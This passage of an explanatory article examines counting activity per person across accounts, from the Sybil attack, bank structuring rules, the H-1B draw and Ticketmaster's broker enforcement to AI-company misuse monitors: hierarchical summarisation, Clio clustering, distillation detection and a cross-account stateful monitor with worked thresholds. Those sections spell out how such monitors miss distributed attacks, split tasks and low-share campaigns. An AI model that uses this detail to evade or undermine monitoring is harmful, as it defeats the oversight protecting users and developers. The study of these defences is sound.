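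Douceur proved that such an attack is always possible unless a trusted authority vouches that each party has only one identity, or unless the system meets conditions that no large system realistically could. The proofs are short. The only direct way for two accounts to show that they have different owners is to complete a task that one owner could not complete for both. A site might therefore send every account a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute. This fails in two ways:

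- Someone whose computer is ten times as powerful as the weakest one the site has to admit can solve ten puzzles in that minute, and so pass as ten people.
- If the site does not test every account at the same moment, there is no limit at all, because one computer can solve the puzzles one after another.

A site could instead let existing members vouch for new ones. But if it takes q members to admit a newcomer, anyone who controls q accounts can use them to admit as many more as they like. Even someone with a single weak computer can get several identities if the members test newcomers at different times. If there are 1,000 honest members and ten must vouch for each newcomer, that person can get a hundred separate groups of ten to vouch for a different name each.

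In a ticket sale, the scarce resource is usually human attention rather than computing power. A CAPTCHA on the sign-up page tests accounts one at a time, so a single team can work through thousands of them. The sneaker reseller that F5 Labs tracked had three weeks to open its 2,600 accounts. A test in the first minutes of a sale comes closer to testing all the accounts simultaneously. But workers for REPS & Company allegedly handled an average of 19 accounts each, and a worker who could run 19 at once could pass as 19 fans.

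Most website operators therefore rely on some outside authority, often without thinking of it as one. In its case against Key Investment Group, the FTC describes how Ticketmaster checks buyers' cards, IP addresses and phones. These checks work only as long as banks, internet providers and phone companies make it inconvenient to have a second card, IP address or phone number. Douceur warned that a change made for unrelated reasons can undermine a system that relies on an outside authority. For example, banks introduced virtual card numbers for reasons unrelated to ticket brokers, but a broker can now get thousands of them.

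*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for an explicit authority to ensure that each person gets only one identity. In practice someone has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority also has to find and withdraw lost or stolen identities.

The result concerns guarantees, so a seller may still catch careless brokers who use one card for thirty accounts. Even a perfect authority could prove only that fifty buyers were fifty different people, not that they were buying for themselves.

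### Cash deposits at American banks

Banks in the United States have counted cash transactions by person for decades. They must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A customer could otherwise avoid a report by making two deposits of $6,000, so the rule also covers totals. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and come to more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits and withdrawals are added up separately, and money deposited over a weekend counts towards the next business day. The totals include transactions at all of a bank's domestic branches.

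The bank adds up a person's deposits across accounts. In an example from FinCEN, someone deposits $5,000 in cash into their own account and later that day deposits $6,000 into their employer's. If the bank knows about both deposits, it has to report them as a total of $11,000. Because the rule includes the words "on behalf of", the bank also adds up deposits that several people make for the same business. A ticket seller with a similar rule could count all the purchases by Elite Events' recruits as the firm's own if the seller knew whom the recruits were buying for.

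FinCEN also had to decide who must add up a customer's transactions when no single employee knows about all of them. In a case put to FinCEN, a customer gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of a money-transfer company on the same day, to send to the same person. Neither transaction required a report on its own, and neither agent knew about the other's. But the company knew about both, so it had to file a report, according to Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism & Financial Institutions*.

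No bank can add up deposits at other banks, however, and customers have exploited this. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report a payment that large, he went from bank to bank, buying one cashier's cheque at each for less than the $10,000 reporting threshold.

Federal law deals with this by making it a crime, called structuring, to split cash transactions to avoid a report. Structuring is illegal even if each deposit would be lawful on its own and the money was honestly earned. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors still have to prove that the person meant to avoid the report, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000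 a day because that is what the shop takes in commits no offence.

Banking rules therefore both require counting and ban evading the count. The BOTS Act bans evasion but does not require ticket sellers to add up anything.

The count is easier for banks than for ticket sellers, for two reasons. Banks must establish who their customers are before opening an account, so they already have the trusted identities that Douceur's result requires. Crossing the threshold also has mild consequences, because the bank files a form and still accepts the money. If the bank attributes a deposit to the wrong person, that person usually loses nothing that day, whereas a fan whose order the seller wrongly cancels may miss the concert.

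A fixed threshold also goes out of date as prices rise. The $10,000 figure dates from the early 1970s, when that sum bought roughly eight times as much as it does now, so banks report many transactions worth far less in real terms than the original threshold. According to Hill (2026), in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, the Treasury Secretary told a House panel in September 2026 that the administration was moving towards relaxing the requirements.

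### The draw for H-1B visas

The US system for allocating skilled-worker visas provides better evidence of what happens when an organisation starts counting by person, because there are published figures from before and after the change. American employers use the H-1B visa to hire foreigners for specialised jobs. Most new visas fall under a cap of 85,000 a year, and far more people want one. Each March, employers register the workers they hope to hire, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a draw to decide who can apply.

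Until 2023, USCIS ran the H-1B visa lottery by drawing from registrations. An employer could register a worker only once, but several employers could each register the same worker. In the draw for fiscal year 2024, USCIS eventually selected about 25% of eligible registrations, so a worker with one registration had about a 25% chance and a worker with five had about 76%. Having several real job offers broke no rule, but because the number of visas was capped, every extra registration reduced other workers' chances.

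SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, describes concern at the time that companies were working together to submit several registrations for the same person. USCIS opened fraud investigations, but to prove collusion it had to show that particular employers had coordinated. For the March 2024 draw, it changed the rules to give each worker one place, however many employers registered them. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), also introduced a passport requirement so that USCIS could recognise the same person in registrations from different employers.

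WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics* reproduces the agency's figures. The draw for each fiscal year takes place in March of the year before.

| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For people with only one | For people with several | Share for people with several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 241,299 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 211,304 | 90,143 | 30% |
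| 2023 | 474,421 | 309,241 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 350,103 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 (first draw by person) | 470,342 | 423,028 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 336,153 | 7,828 | 2% |

In the first year of the new method, registrations for people who had more than one fell by 88%, while registrations for people with only one rose by 21%. The number of different people in the draw barely changed, from about 446,000 to 442,000 by the agency's count, so demand for the visas hadn't collapsed. Before the change, people with several registrations had averaged more than four each, and most of the extra registrations disappeared once they no longer improved anyone's chances.

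USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026) credits the new method for much of the drop in attempts to gain an unfair advantage. The agency is judging its own policy, and its investigations may also have scared off some employers, but the timing supports its claim. The registration fee cannot explain the first year's fall, because it stayed at $10. It rose to $215 for fiscal year 2026, according to SHRM, so the further drop that year may be due in large part to the increase.

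The change worked so well partly because USCIS no longer had to determine whether two employers had colluded or had independently wanted the same engineer. It also helped that the worker was the one who would use the visa, and could not easily get it with someone else's passport. By contrast, a ticket broker's recruits don't intend to use the tickets they buy, so limiting each recruit to one place in a queue still gives the broker as many places as it has recruits.

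Counting by worker also doesn't limit employers, so a large outsourcing company can still register thousands of different people and take a large share of the visas. USCIS still draws by person, but NE Herald's *H-1B 2027 registration alert* reports that from fiscal year 2027 the agency weights the draw towards higher-skilled and higher-paid workers.

### What Ticketmaster already knew

USCIS had the registrations and wanted to stop people from gaming the draw. The FTC alleges that Ticketmaster, which had the orders, had a financial reason not to enforce its limits. The FTC's main evidence is the company's internal reviews, which also show how much a seller can learn by counting one person's orders across accounts.

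The 2018 review traced 6,345 accounts to five brokers, including 3,188 to Key Investment Group and 1,074 to REPS & Company. The government sued these two firms seven and eight years later. At the time of the review, REPS held 102,968 tickets to 1,202 concerts, or about 86 per concert.

Ticketmaster could link many of these accounts without sophisticated detection because the brokers had already connected them in its TradeDesk software. A 2018 presentation cited by the FTC says the average TradeDesk account was connected to about 200 Ticketmaster accounts. Ticketmaster also paid each broker for all its resales in one sum. Brokers could hide the connections between their accounts while buying, but had to reveal them to use TradeDesk and get paid. In October 2019, Ticketmaster used TradeDesk data to look for brokers holding more than eight tickets to an event, and found dozens.

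A count based on TradeDesk would have had some errors. In its table of the twelve largest TradeDesk users, the company listed four as "aggregators", which presumably handled tickets for several brokers. Counting each aggregator as a single buyer would have overstated what any one broker had bought. A broker could also have avoided the count by reselling only on other sites. Neither problem explains why the company left the large single brokers alone.

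According to the complaint, Ticketmaster considered or tried several ways to restrain them:

| When | Measure | What allegedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Allow each of the largest brokers only eight resale listings per event | Declined because of a "serious negative economic impact" |
| 2019 | Limit each IP address to four times the event's limit | Never introduced |
| Early 2020 | Limit each broker to 4, 8 or 16 tickets per concert | Never introduced, after the company estimated the cost |
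| Not dated in the complaint | Group accounts that seem to have the same owner | Tested, then overruled to keep tickets flowing to brokers |
| 2021 | Use an outside company to verify account holders' identities | Introduced, then scaled back |

Ticketmaster's estimate from early 2020 is probably the most telling evidence, because it shows how much the company expected enforcement to cost. Ticketmaster calculated that limits would remove more than five million tickets a year from resale, 55% of the concert tickets brokers listed. It expected to lose nearly $220 million in annual resale revenue and over $26 million in operating income, the latter about $5 for each ticket removed. The pandemic then closed the concert business, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right.

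Of these measures, the identity check came closest to Douceur's trusted authority. Brokers soon complained in online forums that it was blocking their purchases. An employee told executives that the company had made the system less strict for now "since it was too effective", and that brokers could get most of their extra purchases through while executives decided what they wanted. A seller might have a good reason to relax such a check if it also blocked many fans, and the FTC doesn't say what share of ordinary customers it wrongly blocked. But the employee's explanation was about brokers, not blocked fans.

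Resale fees may not be the company's only motive. One broker allegedly used 1,075 accounts to buy 8,518 tickets to a Travis Scott concert in 2024, an average just under the limit of eight per account. Ticketmaster resold 1,149 of them, or 13%. The broker presumably sold many of the others on rival sites, so stopping those purchases might have taken more resale business from the rivals than from Ticketmaster. Brokers also buy tickets to shows that don't sell out, and a seller might not want to lose those sales.

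Live Nation replied in a letter from its executive Dan Wall to Senators Blackburn and Luján. Law Commentary's *Ticketmaster Denies Aiding Scalpers but Announces Policy Overhaul Following FTC Lawsuit* quotes him as acknowledging that the company had let brokers keep multiple accounts, but saying that "calling that conspiracy is specious". He called the FTC's description of TradeDesk as a scalping tool plainly false, and said the software helped brokers manage legitimate inventory. Live Nation would still remove TradeDesk's concert functions to protect its reputation. That may make honest brokers' work harder, and it also removes a convenient way for Ticketmaster to see which accounts belong together.

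Wall also wrote that Ticketmaster already blocked more than 99% of 25 million attempts to open accounts each day, according to Relix's *Ticketmaster Shuts Down TradeDesk Resale Platform Amid FTC Lawsuit*. Up to 250,000 attempts a day could still succeed. Many of those would come from real customers, but the largest purchases in the FTC's cases took only about a thousand accounts.

Under the stricter rule promised in the letter, each customer or broker will be allowed only one account, and Ticketmaster will enforce this with Social Security or other taxpayer numbers and AI-powered screening, mxdwn reports. If Ticketmaster applies the rule consistently, it should make invented identities much harder to use, though it would somewhat reduce customers' privacy. Its effect on companies is less clear, since a broker can set up several, each with its own taxpayer number.

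An identity check would also do little about a broker who hires real people. A Ticketmaster engineer had raised this problem with an executive, comparing a man who pays 1,000 college students to buy eight tickets each with one who creates 1,000 fake accounts. The engineer wrote that the company called the first a legitimate broker and the second a scalper, but "from the fan perspective, we end up with one guy reselling 8000 ...". An identity check would stop the second man, but to stop the first, Ticketmaster would need evidence that the 1,000 students were working for him so that it could count their purchases together.

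### A quota for each person and a record total

Sometimes no one person or group is responsible for the total. arXiv is a free online repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check each submission. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support requests. Each paper added little work, but together they were overwhelming the moderators.

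The time it took to write a paper used to limit how many one person could submit, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who sent far more. AI tools have made this limit much less reliable, so on 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a cap of two new submissions per person each calendar month, which it called a stopgap. A person also may not have more than three papers under consideration at once. The Insider reports that papers moderators reject still count towards the cap, since somebody had to spend time on them.

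Thomas Dietterich, the computer scientist who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). A cap on submissions per person is a sensible response, but arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

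The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. An author with ten papers would need four co-authors with unused quotas.

The total could also have risen without anyone getting around the cap. Suppose 500 people had been submitting ten papers a month each and 35,000 had been submitting one, for a total of 40,000. The cap would cut the first group's papers from 5,000 to 1,000. If AI tools then helped the second group raise its total to 41,500, arXiv would receive 42,500 papers a month, more than before the cap.

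One month's figures cannot show which of these happened, or that the cap failed. Submissions had grown by an average of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years, which would have produced about 41,500 in October, and October had been a record month in earlier years too. Without the cap, the total might have been higher. The cap was also supposed to share moderators' time more fairly, and it may have done that even though it did not stop the growth in submissions.

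arXiv has also made it harder to join. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one, where previously an academic email address was enough. This is a form of vouching, so Douceur's objection applies, and someone with one accepted account might be able to bring in others. But stopping every false identity would not limit the number of real researchers.

Under a quota for each person, the total can still reach the quota multiplied by the number of people. Suppose 100,000 researchers each post three papers a year, which comes to 25,000 a month. If AI tools let all of them use their full quota of two papers a month, arXiv would receive 200,000 a month. Lowering the quota to one would halve that, but the total could still be more than twice October's record, and arXiv would have to turn away the second paper from a researcher who had finished two good ones in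 the same month.

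## Finding coordinated use when no single user looks suspicious

An organisation can count what each person does only if it knows which accounts belong to whom. If it doesn't know, it can still search its records of account activity for groups of accounts that seem to share a purpose, as AI companies have begun to do.

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its AI model Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asks it to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which clicks on advertisements repeatedly so that advertisers pay for visitors who don't exist. A single click looks the same in both cases. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* to explain why the company needed a new kind of monitor for the release.

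### Summarising the summaries

Most AI safety filters check one action at a time. A classifier, software trained to sort text into categories, scores one request and its answer for harm. Adding up a user's scores won't expose a click farm, because if each click scores zero, ten thousand clicks also total zero. The scores leave out the key fact that every click was on the same advertisement.

Hierarchical summarisation, which Anthropic described in February 2025, keeps a short description of each interaction as well. It works in four steps:

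1. A language model summarises each interaction. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that such models process, and may include screenshots. The summary takes up a few hundred tokens and covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. The model takes hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report lists the types of use, discusses possible harms and cites particular interactions.
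3. The model grades the harm, using tiers and examples that staff have written. Its instructions also tell it to flag plainly harmful use that the examples don't cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives in this way.
4. A member of staff reads the flagged report. If it seems right, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

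A click farm should stand out at the second step, where the model processes several hundred summaries of the same click together.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-step summaries with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. Sumers and colleagues say the second-step reports were also highly reliable, but they give no figure and acknowledge that the quality of these reports is harder to measure. The 96% covers only the first step, so it doesn't show how much harmful use the system detects. Reviewers mostly check reports that the model has flagged, so they would rarely learn of a click farm whose report looked harmless.

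The method did less well in an outside test. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had AI models carry out harmful computer tasks, such as turning off a firewall, while other models monitored them. The monitors' average accuracy was 77%, and hierarchical summarisation improved it by up to 13%. The researchers counted only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Each test also covered only one task by one AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself), so the results are a poor guide to whether the method would find a click farm.

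The main weakness of these reports for detecting aggregate harm is that Anthropic usually compiles them one user at a time. If a click farm spread ten thousand clicks over a thousand accounts, the model would write a thousand reports, each describing one account with ten clicks.

### Grouping conversations from many users

Anthropic has another system, Clio, that compares users with one another. In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a model first notes the subject of each conversation. Software then turns that note into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard statistical method groups conversations with similar numbers into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each. Staff can browse the clusters on a kind of map.

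When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, to protect people's privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 chats. Discarding small clusters would also hide a small ring of accounts working together, so Anthropic keeps them when searching for abuse. In those searches, a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to the accounts in it.

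One search turned up a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together, and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to start sexual role-play. This broke the rules, but Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for one such violation, and it says it removed these because they were coordinated.

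Hierarchical summarisation examines one user in depth, guided by a description of possible harms. Clio covers many users in less depth and groups their conversations by subject, harmful or not, so a person has to notice when a cluster looks odd. It costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, it put 94% in the right broad category, but the test measured how well it sorts topics, not how much abuse it finds. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it will miss rare behaviour because it finds only patterns that many conversations share. Anthropic does not automatically ban users based on Clio clusters.

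Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, is the nearest thing to bulk buying in AI. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI firms of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any paying customer might write that, but Anthropic noticed because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

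The repeated prompts revealed unusual activity, but not who was behind it. To find out, Anthropic used IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in one case, shared payment methods. Ticket sellers use the same sort of evidence to link accounts.

### Adding up weak evidence as requests arrive

Clio and hierarchical summarisation both work on stored conversations, so the harm may be over before anyone reads the results. A monitor meant to block harmful requests has to return a result while the user waits.

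*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested an early method that keeps a record for each user. It is meant to catch people who divide a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. A monitor that checks only a user's latest messages can miss the early parts if the user asks many ordinary questions in between. The researchers instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious messages, however old, and had a model judge them together. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The stored messages raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one. Ordinary questions still increased false alarms, and the method assumes that the company can trace every message to one user.

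Some of the same researchers have since built a monitor that doesn't need that assumption. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed it to catch cyberattacks whose steps someone has divided among AI agents in different accounts. For each new request, it does the following:

1. A language model scores the request from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness, using only that conversation.
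2. Software computes the conversation's embedding and compares it with the centre of every existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. The cluster stores the request with its score, removes duplicates and ranks what is left from most to least suspicious.
4. A second check begins if the request's own score is high, though not high enough to refuse it outright, or if the cluster as a whole has gathered enough evidence.
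5. In the second check, a language model receives the most suspicious entries in the cluster, labelled by session, and decides whether to allow or refuse the current request. Its instructions say to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

A cluster has enough evidence when its *k* highest scores add up to more than a threshold *T* and each is above a minimum *m*. The researchers set these values using data they kept out of the final test. Comparing each new request with cluster centres instead of every earlier conversation also saves a lot of time. If 100,000 earlier conversations fall into 1,000 clusters, the software makes 1,000 comparisons per request instead of 100,000.

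Suppose *k* is 4, *T* is 1.6 and *m* is 0.3, and that a request needs a score of 0.7 to trigger the second check by itself. Six accounts send requests to an AI agent:

| Account | Request | Score | Cluster | Sum of the cluster's four highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Click on a shoe advertisement, then close the page | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| B | Correct the spelling in a letter | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
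| C | Open the same advertisement and wait five seconds | 0.45 | 1 | 0.80 |
| D | Test every button on the user's own website | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| E | Click on the same advertisement | 0.40 | 1 | 1.30 |
| F | Click on the same advertisement from a new browser | 0.50 | 1 | 1.70 |

No single request scores near 0.7, but account F's request brings the first cluster's total above 1.6. The second model now receives the requests from A, C, E and F together, and may well refuse F's. Account D's website test is in the same cluster because it also involves clicking, but its score is too low to count as evidence. The clicks for A, C and E have already gone through because there was too little evidence to stop them.

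Only the highest scores count because otherwise a popular subject would cross the threshold through volume alone. A thousand requests that each scored 0.01 would add up to 10.

### How well it worked

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on AI agents doing hacking exercises, with the work for each exercise divided among several accounts. They mixed 50 of these simulated attacks into records of ordinary coding and web-browsing agents, and repeated the test five times with different ordinary traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it, and defined the false alarm rate as the share of ordinary conversations in which it refused something. They compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but judged each conversation alone.

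| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarm rate (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, counted in the attacker's steps. In one comparison, it took 25.4 steps, against 37.2 for the standard monitor. However, it also caught more of the attacks in that comparison (85.0% against 68.3%), and the researchers counted a missed attack as lasting its full length. Some of the 30% therefore comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same attacks sooner.

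About 99% of requests went through with negligible extra delay, because the second model had so little to do. The rest took noticeably longer.

The new cross-account monitor's advantage over a standard monitor shrinks as ordinary traffic grows. A standard monitor looks at one conversation at a time, so the amount of traffic should make little difference to how well it does. A cross-account monitor has to pick related requests out of everything that resembles them. With ten ordinary conversations for each harmful one, it caught up to 87.2% of attacks at a false alarm rate of no more than 3.09%. With a hundred, catching 85.0% required a false alarm rate of 4.30%. In a test with 27,200 ordinary conversations, that rate means refusing something in about 1,170 of them. Harmful conversations are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred at a large AI company, and nobody has published results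 for the monitor at such low rates.

The researchers also had six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked spend two months trying to defeat it. These testers found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, none of which contained enough evidence. The final version therefore compares each request with a set of related clusters. The monitor also helped against ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people reuse what has worked for them, even from a new account. It didn't catch everything, and Brown and colleagues say a determined attacker could hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

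### Tests on other data

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, asked what a company can learn from messages alone if it cannot link the accounts. Khilar used about a million real messages to a chatbot and set aside messages from 17 later weeks for a final test. Khilar then inserted 50 accounts that were jointly collecting answers for distillation. Each sent about as many messages as a typical user, so no account stood out. The monitor built a profile of each account's topics and searched for a group whose profiles differed from normal in the same way, using groups from earlier weeks for comparison.

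The monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of the test weeks, depending on the version, and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. When the accounts in a campaign also sent ordinary messages, the best version still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, but the others mostly failed. In an earlier round of testing, monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost nothing.

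These results depended on the 50 accounts making up a large share, 14% to 50%, of all the accounts under observation. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no version both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. Such a monitor detects groups of accounts with an unusual shared interest but can't tell why they share it, so it also couldn't distinguish distillation from legitimate work that looks like it. When ten accounts ran a standard set of maths questions, as a customer comparing AI models might, the three main versions raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks.

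A monitor may also flag misuse at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups on single conversations, many of which divided a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. On the divided tasks, letting the monitor see the whole conversation instead of only the latest message raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96. But even the better monitors gave their first warning at the right time, between the AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task, in only 33% to 50% of cases. Most of the mistimed warnings came too early, often during preparations that did no direct harm.

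Software that searches for coordinated accounts on social media usually links those that post the same things at about the same time, then picks out the most tightly linked group. But some group will always be the most tightly linked, even if everyone acted independently. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, examined 26 influence operations whose accounts were already known. In nearly every kind of activity, they found a group linked more tightly than chance would explain, but it often wasn't the real operation. The result also depended on what they counted as chance. One of their methods accounts for many people reacting to a popular post within minutes, so that a burst of activity doesn't count as evidence of coordination.

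### What a ticket seller could use

The cross-account monitor would probably fail if a ticket seller copied it unchanged. It looks for split plans like the burglar's, whose steps are dangerous only in combination. The second model can recognise a cyberattack when given the pieces together, but ninety orders for Tate McRae tickets would look like ordinary demand even when viewed together.

Adding up the four highest suspicion scores wouldn't catch the broker either. If an ordinary order for three tickets scored 0.02, the total would be about 0.08 whether the broker had placed four orders or four thousand. If the seller added up every score instead, a sold-out concert would cross the threshold with no broker involved. Clustering by meaning doesn't help either, because everyone in the sale is asking for the same thing, whereas Anthropic could spot distillation because its other customers ask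 about many different subjects.

A broker's accounts may also be too small a share of the buyers to detect. If each buyer took three tickets, about 6,300 buyers would fill the arena in Cleveland, and the 55 accounts that Elite Events allegedly used there would be less than 1% of them. Khilar's 2.5% figure comes from chatbot messages and isn't a fixed limit for ticket sales, but it suggests that finding a broker within a single concert's sales would be difficult.

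Looking across many concerts is more promising, because it resembles Khilar's search for accounts that move together. Fans buy tickets to artists they like, while a broker uses accounts to buy whatever is likely to sell out. Suppose a seller has 10 million customers, and each of five very different concerts attracts 1% of them. If people's tastes in the five were unrelated, a given customer would have a one in 10 billion chance of going to all five, and the seller would expect to find nobody who did. Fifty such accounts would be worth investigating. Real tastes do overlap, so there would be more innocent matches than this estimate suggests. A broker could avoid the pattern by using each account only once, but would then have to pay for new accounts every time.

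The seller would have to be careful about what it treats as normal. Timing is poor evidence in a ticket sale because thousands of unconnected fans click at the same second, so a seller would need to make an allowance like the one Iannucci and colleagues made for popular posts. Past sales are also a doubtful guide. In Khilar's test, the detection rate of the monitor's best version fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign grew slowly during the weeks the monitor spent learning what normal traffic looked like. Brokers have been buying from ticket sellers for decades, so any record of normal sales already includes their purchases.

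Scoring orders for weak signs of evasion could work better than scoring them for harm. A new account, a proxy address or a virtual card proves little by itself, but adding up the scores across a broker's orders would be useful. These signs wouldn't expose an employee who buys six tickets from a genuine account at home. Distillation is similarly hard to detect when a service passes real customers' questions on to an AI model. Khilar describes one such service that sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, about six per account per day, and argues that no monitor could identify them by their content if they matched ordinary users' requests.

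The employee's purpose may become clear later, when the tickets appear on a resale site. But a fan who can't go to a concert also lists tickets for resale, and the broker differs only in listing more of them, so the seller would again have to work out which listings belong together.

Behaviour can help a seller find the rest of a group's accounts if the seller already has some of them. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of the accounts in a campaign, it recovered 96% to 100% of the full set, although the test assumed that the monitor knew how many accounts there were and had ideal thresholds. A seller who had connected 15 of a broker's 50 accounts through a shared card could search for others with the same buying history, then check each new account for a shared phone or address before acting.

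Ticket sellers also have more time than AI companies. An AI company can't take back an answer, so its monitor has to stop a request before the model responds. A ticket seller can cancel an order weeks later, so it could run a slow analysis overnight, as Anthropic does with stored conversations, and have staff check each group before cancelling anything. Staff would need to check because friends who follow an artist from city to city may buy tickets to the same twenty shows within minutes of one another.

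## What aggregate monitoring costs legitimate users

Staff who check flagged accounts before cancelling orders may find that most of those accounts belong to fans. Even an accurate monitor can produce this result, because fans vastly outnumber brokers. Legitimate users also give up personal data, spend time proving they are human, and have to explain themselves if they buy the way a broker does.

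### When most blocked accounts belong to fans

Suppose a ticket seller has a million accounts and a monitor that catches 90% of brokers' accounts. Its false alarm rate, here the share of legitimate accounts it wrongly flags, is 1%. If the seller blocks every flagged account, the result depends on how many accounts brokers hold:

| | Brokers hold 2% of accounts | Brokers hold 0.2% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
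| Brokers' accounts | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Brokers' accounts blocked | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| Legitimate accounts | 980,000 | 998,000 |
| Legitimate accounts blocked | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| Innocent share of blocked accounts | 35% | 85% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both cases and blocks about the same number of fans, but the second case has only a tenth as many brokers to catch. As a result, more than five out of six accounts flagged in the second case belong to fans, even though the monitor clears 99% of fans. A manager who knows the 99% figure might mistakenly assume that a flagged account almost certainly belongs to a broker.

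The seller would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02%, or one fan in 5,000, to get the innocent share down to 10% in that case. It could get closer by requiring two separate signs before blocking anyone, such as a shared card and a buying history that matches another account's. If each sign appeared on 90% of brokers' accounts and 1% of fans', and the two were unrelated, the seller would block 1,620 brokers' accounts and about 100 fans'. But such signs are often related. Couples who share a card also tend to go to the same concerts, so many fans who show one sign will also show the other.

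Strict enforcement may still help fans as a group. Another fan buys a wrongly cancelled seat, so the mistake changes which fans attend but not how many, and cancelling a broker's tickets gives more fans a chance to buy at face value. But a fan who loses a seat is worse off than one who never had it, since they may already have paid for a train and a hotel. When brokers hold 0.2% of accounts, the seller blocks between five and six fans for every broker's account it stops. That might be worth it when the broker's account holds eight tickets to a sold-out show, but it is hardly worth it for two tickets to a half-empty one.

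In February 2025 Ticketmaster cancelled some fans' tickets to the Oasis reunion tour. It emailed them that it had identified bots in their purchases and gave them a form to dispute this. One buyer, Leighah Conroy, called this "totally out of order" because she had spent all day trying to get tickets, according to TheTicketingBusiness' *Ticketmaster cancels fans tickets to Oasis concerts* (2025). Ticketmaster had reason to be strict. Live Nation's chief executive had said that "multi billions" of bots hit the sale, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Ticketmaster cancels some Oasis reunion tour tickets*, though he was probably counting attempts rather than individual bots.

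The complaints don't show how often Ticketmaster was wrong, because a broker who lost tickets could have made the same complaints. The number of orders reinstated on appeal would be better evidence, although it would leave out fans who never appealed.

### Harmless groups that no monitor can tell apart

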